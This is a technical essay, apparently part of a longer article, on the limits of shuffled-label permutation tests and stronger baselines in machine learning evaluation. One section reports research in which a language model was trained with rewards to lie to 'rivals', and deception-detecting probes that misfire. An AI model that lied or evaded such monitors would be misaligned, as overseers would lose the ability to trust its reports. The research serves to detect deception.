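Korkmaz compared four analyses that predicted three-year survival from gene activity in the ovarian cancer samples. The most careful had an AUROC of 0.610. The least careful had 0.810, because its features included a noisy copy of the outcome. All four nulls were centred near 0.5, and all four analyses had p = 0.002, the smallest value possible with 500 shuffles, so the p-values could not show which analysis had the leak.

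The result differs if each shuffle recomputes the feature. Target encoding, for instance, replaces a category such as a postcode with the share of positives in it. If the team includes the test labels in this calculation, each test case's own label helps set its feature. Sharma added a random category that couldn't predict anything, with about five cases per value, and encoded it this way. AUROC rose by 2.4 percentage points on average. In a separate experiment with logistic regression, the gain was 5.9 points with two cases per value and 0.6 with fifty, because a single label matters less in a larger category.

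The gain can be far larger when positives are rare. Suppose a team divides 1,000 cases, 20 of them positive, into 200 random groups of five and gives each case its group's share of positives. Every positive gets at least 1/5, while about 92% of negatives are in groups with no positives and get 0. Ranking the cases by this share alone gives an AUROC of about 0.96, even though the groups are random. If the team computes the feature once and then shuffles the labels, p will be tiny. If it recomputes the feature after each shuffle, the shuffled AUROCs will also average 0.96 and p will be about 0.5. The team also has to repeat any feature selection after each shuffle.

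Choosing a model by its test score is another leak that a shuffle can expose. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines methods for detecting anomalous graphs, where some researchers save the model repeatedly during training and report whichever version does best on the test data. For eight older detectors, this raised AUROC by 5.56 percentage points over the last saved version. Picking the best version again for each of 200 shuffles of the test labels still gave an average gain of 3.28 points, although shuffled labels carry no signal. For eight more recent methods, the gains were 6.69 points with the real labels and 5.34 with shuffled ones. The searches on shuffled labels considered more versions than the original rule allows, so they give an upper limit on the gain from luck.

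Preparation steps that don't use labels matter much less. When Sharma standardized the features before splitting the data, the average AUROC changed by 0.01 percentage points, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* also found the effect negligible.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a real pattern in the data that has little to do with what the model is supposed to detect. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a model seemed to detect hip fractures on X-rays. The type of scanner could also be identified perfectly from the images. On a test set that balanced fracture risk across patient and hospital variables, the model predicted no better than chance.

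In one of the public mammogram collections that Toufah and colleagues examined, a classifier given only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio of each image separated suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.979. A model trained on those images could easily pass a plain shuffled-label test without learning anything about breast tissue. Resizing all the images to the same dimensions didn't solve the problem, because simple measures of texture still gave an AUROC of 0.847.

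Some shortcuts are hard to anticipate. In another collection, part of each patient's identifier showed which batch the images came from, and that part alone predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.775. Toufah and colleagues kept only one batch, which then passed their checks on image dimensions and texture. They later found that the serial number in the patient identifier predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.993.

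The remedy is to shuffle labels only within levels of the confounder, as in the earlier emergency department example. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) shows that the resulting null distribution is centred away from chance whenever the confounder affects the predictions, and that the size of the shift roughly indicates how large that effect is. A model that clearly beats this null has learned something besides the confounder. This works only for confounders that the team has thought of and recorded.

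Removing a confounder from the features can create a new leak. *Confound-leakage* tests for this by shuffling the features while leaving the confounder and the labels in place. The shuffled features contain no information about the label, so any score above chance after the adjustment must come from the adjustment.

### Is a shuffle a good leak detector?

*PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, October 2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends a permutation test when a model's results look too good. The user shuffles the training labels and retrains the model, which should then have an AUROC of about 0.5. A much higher score may point to data leakage or an error in the procedure.

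That is good advice if the shuffled scores are high on average, because some information about the labels must then have survived the shuffle, and the table can help locate it. But a single high score proves little, especially when the tester shuffles only the training labels. In their sepsis test, Kolev and colleagues retrained the models on shuffled labels and compared their predictions with the true labels of the other hospital's patients. The shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.514, but their standard deviation was 0.248, three times the 0.080 that the chance formula gives for 28 positives and 25 negatives. Sepsis changes the activity of most genes, so even random training labels can produce a good separation in one direction or the other, as in the earlier example with a single feature. A shuffled AUROC of 0.75 would therefore have been unremarkable even without a leak.

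Shuffling only the training labels also fails to detect duplicates between the training and test data, even when every training copy gets the same new label, because the test copy keeps its true label.

A clean analysis should score near chance on shuffled labels, but so does one that uses a precomputed copy of the label or a scanner shortcut. Achterweust and colleagues don't claim that a score near chance rules out a leak, and their workflow includes a separate check for identical records in the training and test data. When their students suspected a leak in a published model, they settled the question by reading the code.

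In *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness*, Bogdan, Salim and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 108 intensive care patients would die. After they shuffled the labels, the AUROC was about 0.55, which they took as support for "the absence of evaluation leakage". Yet some of their models used the highest level of breathing support that a patient needed in the first 72 hours, which nobody can know at admission. They recognized this problem and based their main results on models without that feature. They couldn't have detected the problem by shuffling the labels, because shuffling also breaks the link between breathing support and death.

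*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security classifier for language models, uses an even weaker check. It compares the model's existing predictions with shuffled labels and treats the resulting AUROC of 0.5146 as evidence that the model isn't recognizing individual rows of the data. But fixed predictions have an average AUROC of 0.5 against shuffled labels no matter how they were produced, so even a model that had copied every answer would pass this check.

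### A probe that fits two labels

A model can also pass the shuffled-label test without any leak and still not measure what it is named for. Researchers hope to use truth probes to catch language models lying. These probes are supposed to read what is true from a model's activations, whatever the model then outputs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) shows that the training data may not determine what such a probe measures.

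In Jayabahu's game, the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and then someone asks the language model for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

| Who is asking | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The secret value and the prescribed answer always match in these conversations, so training on either one produces the same probe. More of these conversations can't show which of the two the probe has learned.

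With rivals, the secret value and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so the probe ranks a pair of conversations correctly by one label whenever it ranks the pair wrongly by the other. If the probe's AUROC is A for the secret value, it is therefore 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, until it lied to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on allies at the model's last layer had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value and an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score for the secret value therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

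The solution is to train on allies and rivals together. The two labels then disagree in about half of the training cases, so no probe can fit both. Jayabahu also changed the code for the answer in every conversation, for example "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so that the letter the model was about to write didn't reveal the value. These probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for the secret value on the same activations, so the activations still contained the value in a form that a linear probe could read.

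No label shuffle could have revealed the problem. In conversations with allies, the secret values and the prescribed answers are identical, so shuffling either list gives the same null distribution and the same p-value. The test compares a set of labels with random rearrangements of itself, not with another set that might explain the score equally well. In conversations with rivals, a shuffle would show that a score of 0.006 is far too low to be chance, but it wouldn't show what the probe was detecting.

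Jayabahu's mixed training set was about twice as large as the ally-only one, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying yet. Since the prompt states the secret value, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a harder version, one model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and that model didn't lie to rivals consistently.

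A related problem is that a probe retrained for each new condition may transfer worse than one trained once. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained on allies for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the secret value in conversations with rivals, while a single probe trained on a different version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the single probe had 0.986. However, keeping one probe isn't always better. In a test that moved probes to the harder game, an old probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 where retrained ones reached 1.000.

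### Deception probes and spurious cues

Probes have also failed in less artificial settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied probes trained on pairs of prompts, one telling a language model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The model's response is the same factual statement in both cases, so the training label records which instruction the model was given, not whether the statement is a lie.

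The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, but it ranged from 0.984 to 0.374. The lowest score was on a dataset where the model knows the truth but is under pressure to lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one case, it flagged as deceptive a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model departs from its role, even if the role calls for a lie. They also cite earlier studies that found similar problems, including probes that misclassified negated versions of their own training sentences.

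Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. On the worst dataset, prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers chose those prompts for their results on the same dataset, so 0.697 is probably a little too high.

A shuffled-label test on the training pairs would almost certainly be significant, because the two instructions affect the activations differently. It would show only that the probe can distinguish the instructions, not that it can detect lies. Jayabahu's explanation may or may not apply here, since that study didn't try to reproduce these failures. In both studies, though, the training labels could stand for more than one thing, and only cases where the possible meanings would give different labels can show which one the probe learned.

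### How many positives the test needs

Now suppose the p-value is large. How much this means depends on the test's power, which the team can estimate from the chance distribution of the AUROC. With P positives and many more negatives, that distribution has a standard deviation of about 1/√(12P). For significance at a one-sided 5% level, the observed AUROC has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. To get there 80% of the time, the classifier's true AUROC has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher, since 80% of a bell curve lies above that distance below its mean. Therefore

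true AUROC − 0.5 = (1.645 + 0.842) / √(12P)

and solving for P gives

P ≈ 0.515 / (true AUROC − 0.5)²

For a true AUROC of 0.6, P is about 52. At a prevalence of 2%, that means about 2,600 held-out cases.

This calculation assumes a bell curve, independent cases, and the same standard deviation for a real classifier as for a useless one. The last assumption makes little difference at an AUROC of 0.6. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a more exact calculation gives 51. With such scores, as Toufah and colleagues point out, an AUROC of 0.6 means the average positive scores only 0.36 standard deviations above the average negative.

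| True AUROC | Positives needed for 80% power | Power with 20 positives and 980 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 206 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 52 | 46% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 74% |
| 0.70 | 13 | 92% |

In the running example, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.6 would fail the test more often than it passed. Halving the distance between the true AUROC and 0.5 quadruples the number of positives needed.

The table holds the classifier's quality fixed, but a small dataset also tends to produce a worse classifier. Korkmaz simulated both effects by generating data with a real signal, then training and testing with cross-validation. The test was significant in 57% of simulations with 100 cases, 82% with 250, 98% with 500 and 100% with 1,000. These figures average over weak and strong signals, and they are slightly inflated because the test used fixed predictions and gave false alarms about 8% of the time instead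 of 5%.

### Confidence intervals

Unlike a p-value alone, a confidence interval shows which true scores are compatible with the data. Suppose the team's classifier has an AUROC of 0.55 on 20 positives and 980 negatives, and another team's has an AUROC of 0.51 on 500 positives and 24,500 negatives. Both results have p ≈ 0.22, but the approximate 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.68 for the first team and 0.48 to 0.54 for the second. The second team can therefore rule out a useful classifier, while the first team's true AUROC could still be 0.65.

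The team can get an interval with the bootstrap. It draws a new sample of cases from its held-out data, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Each case keeps its label and case score, so the bootstrap scores centre on the observed score, whereas shuffled scores centre on chance. If the cases come in groups, the team has to draw whole groups.

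To claim that there is no signal, researchers should decide beforehand which AUROC would be too low to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. A large p-value can't support that claim. *Confound-leakage* makes the same point about permutation tests and instead uses a Bayesian method to estimate the probability that a difference is negligible.

A bootstrap interval can't show the uncertainty in a score that has reached its maximum. Every patient in the sepsis study scored higher than every healthy person, so every bootstrap sample has an AUROC of exactly 1 and the interval has no width. Treating the 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of one patient and one healthy person as independent would give an interval of 0.995 to 1.000, but they aren't independent, because they involve only 53 people. Kolev and colleagues instead used 25 pairs with no person in common and reported only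 a lower bound of 0.887. If the true AUROC were 0.887, all 25 pairs would be in the right order about 5% of the time, because 0.887<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.05.

### Planting a known signal

A formula can't show whether the team's own procedure works. The code may contain a bug, or the model may be unable to find a weak signal among thousands of features. The team can check this by planting a signal of known size:

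1. Shuffle the labels of the training and held-out cases, keeping groups together where necessary. This removes any real signal.
2. Add a feature made of random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Give it a mean of 0 for the new negatives and 0.36 for the new positives, so that it has an AUROC of about 0.6 by itself.
3. Run the whole analysis, including the shuffled-label test, and save the p-value.
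4. Repeat a few hundred times with new random numbers, and count how often p is 0.05 or less.

The share of significant results is the procedure's power to detect that signal. The team should also run the check with a mean of 0 for both classes. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share suggests a mistake in the test. If the team has a separate held-out set and keeps the predictions fixed, 200 repetitions need only 200 training runs.

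The planted signal should resemble the one the team hopes to find. A linear model may easily detect a shift in a single feature but miss a pattern that depends on two features together, so detecting the shift is no evidence that the model would detect the pattern.

Teams can test their leak checks the same way. Korkmaz planted several kinds of leak in data with no real signal and scanned each feature for a suspiciously close match with the outcome. The scan caught a noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 simulations but never caught a feature that held each patient's average outcome. A shuffled-label test was significant for both leaks in every simulation. On real data, where nobody knows in advance that there is no signal, those p-values would have looked like evidence that the model had found one.

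## Baselines that ask for more than chance

A shuffled-label test compares a model with chance, the lowest standard a useful model has to meet. A team can build several stricter comparisons from its own data. Most of them compare the model with another predictor that can learn from the cases, unlike the Dutch Draw baseline, which ignores their features.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
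| A simple model on a few obvious features | Is the complicated model worth having? |
| The same network with random weights | Did training the network contribute anything? |
| A classifier denied the relevant input | Could the score have come from something else? |
| A control task with learnable random labels | How much could the classifier have memorised? |
| A fresh cohort | Does the result hold for other people, sites or years? |

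### A simple model on a few obvious features

Biologists want to predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when they boost two genes at once. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data for later reuse. The main baseline added up the effects of boosting each gene separately. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. On a second task, predicting the effects of altering genes that weren't altered in the training data, none consistently beat a baseline that always predicted the average of the training data.

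The baseline has to be a serious attempt. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that the developers of one foundation model had already compared it with a linear model, but apparently set up the linear model to predict no change for any unseen gene. The choice of score matters too. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled, because newer benchmarks use scores on which the foundation models do better.

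A simple baseline can also show what a failed test means. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) built their own model of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. When they used it to tell which movement a person was imagining, its AUROC was 0.507, close to chance. A shuffled-label test would have suggested that the recordings contained no information about the movement. But a logistic regression on the strength of the EEG in five frequency bands reached 0.741 on the same recordings, so the problem was in the model. When they probed each stage of the model, an early stage reached 0.708, but the later stages lost the information.

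The shuffled-label test is also worth running on the simple model. On an eight-class emotion recognition task, the frequency-band baseline beat all six EEG models that Jeon and colleagues tested, but its F1, averaged over the classes, was only 0.168 to 0.220. When they retrained it on 500 sets of shuffled training labels, the average F1 was about 0.118, and no run reached the score from the real labels (p = 0.002). The baseline was poor but better than chance, so an EEG model would have had to do better than chance to beat it.

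### The same network with random weights

A network with random weights still turns similar inputs into similar lists of numbers, and its architecture may already suit the data. A probe trained on those numbers and the true labels can therefore score well even though the network itself has learned nothing. To measure what training added, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and keeps the architecture, cases, labels and type of probe the same. A shuffled-label test instead keeps the trained weights and randomizes the labels.

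The random network's score can be surprisingly high. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes on the activations of a small language model were right 94% of the time with trained weights and 84% with random ones. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) classified nuclear events from particle tracks. A probe on a random network scored higher than always guessing the most common class, and training the network usually raised the score further. The first gain was larger than the second in all 16 combinations of architecture and task.

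*Reason to Play* (2026) uses the activations of language models to predict the brain activity of people playing video games. The trained models did 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as random networks, which the researchers added because earlier work had raised doubts about whether beating shuffled data was a meaningful standard for such predictions.

The control also works for scores that don't measure accuracy. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into features that researchers hope to interpret, and an automated pipeline rates how well short descriptions explain those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratings were similar for trained and random language models in many settings. A good rating therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

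Comparing a trained model with one random network is not enough, because scores vary between random networks. When Jeon and colleagues drew two sets of random weights for the same model and task, the two scores differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. A trained model that beats a single random copy by 0.03 may be ahead only because that copy happened to score low.

### Withholding the input that should matter

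Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight AI systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, a medical language model that was given only the text of each question, was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the systems that were given the X-rays (47.9% and 46.6%). On a set of 452 questions where always answering "yes" would have scored 100%, the text-only model scored 91.8% and beat the system that did best on the full set, which was given the X-rays.

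The text-only model did well because of how the researchers assembled the questions. When asked whether a finding was present, it received the same words for patients with and without the finding, so it couldn't tell them apart, and its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, which is chance level. If a withheld-input baseline scores well, the team should first check whether a different metric or a better mix of cases would remove the advantage.

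Such a baseline shows that a model can pass a test without the input, but not whether a given model ignores the input. To check this, Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question and swapped in an X-ray from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. One system never changed a correct answer, because it said "yes" to everything. Four others changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers, so they were using the image but often kept an answer that no longer fitted it. The researchers repeated the audit on 1,380 questions from a second X-ray collection, and every system fell into the same category.

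*MedQA-MM* (2026) reports a similar baseline for medical questions with images. A model given only the question and the answer options was right 53.75% of the time. One model that was also given the image got 68.0%, but another got only 48.0%. Without the baseline, 48.0% might look like moderate skill at reading medical images.

### Blind baselines

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, usually by measuring how the model responds to it. Researchers evaluate a method on members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which weren't. A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate the two sets without querying the model. If the sets are otherwise alike, the baseline should do no better than chance.

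Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built blind classifiers, which do not query the model, for eight published evaluation datasets. On all eight, they beat the best reported method that queried the model, though by less than a percentage point on three. The gap was largest on WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and whose non-members are from after 2023. With false alarms limited to 5% of non-members, the best published method identified 43.2% of the members, a rule based on the latest date in each text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%.

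Removing the obvious differences didn't solve the problem. In one dataset of old books, members and non-members were matched by publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of its files between the times the two groups were collected. For example, a link ending in ".htm" had changed to end in ".html". A blind classifier using small differences like this found 55.1% of the members with 1% false alarms, compared with 18.8% for the best published method.

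Many of these methods would have passed a shuffled-label test, as with other shortcuts. Braun therefore requires any probe for benchmark contamination to be compared against both randomized labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the suspect and reference items.

The better solution is to make the two sets alike from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used open models whose developers had shuffled the training data and published the order. They took a copy of a model saved partway through training, and used texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members. Four blind classifiers then had AUROCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six published methods had AUROCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues point to later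 work in which membership inference did succeed, using an attack that takes much more computation because it requires training many reference models.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well because the model's activations contain the answer, or because the probe has memorised which inputs go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and used it wherever that word appeared, so "run" might always be labelled an adjective. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

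| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network can also learn nearly any list of labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

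A control task and a permutation null randomize labels differently and measure different things. A plain shuffle would reassign the tags among all the occurrences of words in the text, so the same word would get unrelated tags in different places and no probe could do much better than guessing the most common tag. A control task gives each word one random label and keeps it the same in the training and test data. The probe can learn these labels by recognizing words, and its score measures how well it does so. A p-value also usually requires many shuffles, whereas selectivity is a single difference.

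A shuffled-label test is more like a control task when the shuffle moves the labels of whole groups. In the study of Parkinson's voice recordings described earlier, each participant kept the same made-up diagnosis in training and testing, which makes it a control task with people in place of words. The classifier predicted the made-up diagnoses about as well as it predicted the real ones, so its selectivity was about zero.

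Selectivity can reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks that accuracy barely shows. Linear probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, but their selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words.

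There are good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it an odd comparison for a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on a control task. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers question whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone, since the model's representation may make those labels easy to learn. Low selectivity is a reason to try a simpler probe, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

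Outside language, the tester has to choose what to use in place of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states would succeed in an experiment. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could gain from recognizing position alone. To measure that gain, one control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, with average AUROC gaps of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested, so the probes had learned more than position.

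### A worked case: five models of brain recordings

Marzieh Zare combined most of these comparisons in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, which tests five pretrained EEG models. The study keeps each model's weights frozen and trains a probe on its output. It then applies four controls: stronger handcrafted features, random weights, shuffled labels, and further training of the model on scrambled labels. These are the AUROCs for four of the tasks:

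| Task | Model | Pretrained | Shuffled labels, mean (SD) | p | Random weights | Best handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 (0.073) | 0.0099 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 (0.090) | 0.0198 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 (0.010) | 0.0099 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
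| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (Korean cohort) | REVE | 0.570 | Not run | Not run | 0.667 | 0.736 |

The first row shows most clearly why a shuffled-label test isn't enough. BIOT scored 0.836, and none of the 100 shuffles reached that, so p is as small as 100 shuffles allow. But the same network with random weights scored 0.835, and so did a logistic regression on handcrafted features such as the strength and regularity of the signal. The recordings clearly contain information about the diagnosis, but there is no evidence that BIOT's pretraining helped extract it. A modest benefit is still possible, because Zare tried only one set of random weights for BIOT and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

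Pretraining looks more useful for detecting seizures. REVE beat three randomly initialized copies of itself, which averaged 0.691. It also led the best handcrafted features by 5.4 points, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 11.2, and those features were at a disadvantage because the stored recordings had lost the signal's original amplitude.

The pretrained models did worst on the Korean cohort. Simple handcrafted features reached 0.734 on its 1,187 recordings and a larger set of features reached 0.736, while the five models ranged from 0.527 to 0.677. REVE with random weights did better than pretrained REVE in all three runs, though this comparison split the recordings differently from the main one. The results may understate the models' performance, because the models received these signals in volts, without the rescaling that Zare used for the other tasks.

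The cohort also doesn't test whether a trained classifier works in a new country, because every probe was trained on some Korean recordings and tested on others. To test that, a team has to apply its trained classifier unchanged to the new cases, as in the sepsis study described earlier. Repeating the whole analysis in a new cohort, as Zare did, shows whether the method works there.

The scrambled-label control is the least conclusive. Zare trained REVE further on Western recordings and then tested it on a two-class version of the Korean task. The AUROC was 0.8397 after training with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones, so there is no sign that the correct labels helped. However, the runs with correct labels could last twice as long, so they differed in maximum training length as well as labels.

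Another probe classified recordings by which of two datasets they came from, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five models. A probe could therefore reach a perfect score without detecting any disease if researchers took their patients from one dataset and their healthy volunteers from the other.

### How much the spread of the null can vary

The standard deviations in the table differ by a factor of seven or more because the studies shuffled different units. Each patient in the seizure data had both seizure and non-seizure windows, so Zare shuffled the labels of 9,712 four-second windows within patients. The null's standard deviation was only 0.010. An Alzheimer's diagnosis applies to a whole person, so those labels were shuffled among 65 participants. The null's standard deviation was 0.073 for BIOT and 0.114 for a version of the test that averaged REVE's output for each person.

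For 36 patients and 29 healthy people, the chance formula for AUROC gives a standard deviation of 0.073, the same as that of BIOT's null distribution. The 13,170 windows in that dataset therefore gave no more protection against a lucky score than 65 independent cases would. Shuffling the labels of individual windows would have given a standard deviation of about 0.005.

An AUROC of 0.60 would be almost ten standard deviations above chance on the seizure task but not significant at 0.05 on the Alzheimer's task. The seizure task's standard deviation of 0.010 is probably too small, because a seizure lasts for many consecutive windows and shuffling within patients scatters their labels. A circular shift would have kept them together. REVE's score of 0.793 is so far above the null that a larger standard deviation is unlikely to change the conclusion, but it could matter for a weaker model.

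### What a report should state

Zare recommends that EEG studies report which data the model was pretrained on, along with results for strong handcrafted features, random weights and shuffled labels. Jeon and colleagues add that researchers should choose the layer to probe on validation data, since choosing it on the test data raised their scores by 0.034 on average. They also want researchers to report what changes between repeated runs, because a new random seed may change the data split, the starting weights or both.

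The table below lists the details readers need about a shuffled-label test on private data. All its results are invented, to show what a complete report on the running example might look like.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Data and groups | 1,000 held-out records from 1,000 patients, 20 positive. Two departments supplied 500 records each, with 12 and 8 positives. |
| Score | AUROC, chosen in advance, with ties counted as half. One model tested. |
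| Shuffle scheme | Labels shuffled within each department |
| Steps refitted | None. The team trained and chose the model on other patients and kept its predictions fixed. |
| Number of shuffles | 9,999, with the number and the seed chosen in advance |
| Null mean and spread | Mean 0.52, standard deviation 0.06 |
| Observed score and p-value | 0.70. Twelve shuffles did at least as well, so p = 13/10,000 = 0.0013. |
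| 95% interval | 0.57 to 0.82, from resampling patients |
| Simple model | Record length and ten keywords: 0.66. Difference 0.04, with a 95% interval of −0.08 to 0.16. |
| Random weights | Five random copies of the network: 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Relevant input withheld | Department, date and author, without the text: 0.60 |
| Fresh cohort | The same model on 600 records from another hospital, 15 positive: 0.61, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.76 |

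The null mean is above 0.5 because the classifier tends to give higher case scores to records from the department with more positives. The excess over the null mean is therefore 0.18, compared with 0.20 over 0.5.

With these results, the team could say that the records contain a signal that the department doesn't explain, and that its trained network finds more of it than the random copies do. The team couldn't say that the network is better than counting keywords or that it works at another hospital. If the network's real advantage over keywords is 0.04, the team would need about 180 positives to have a 50% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.
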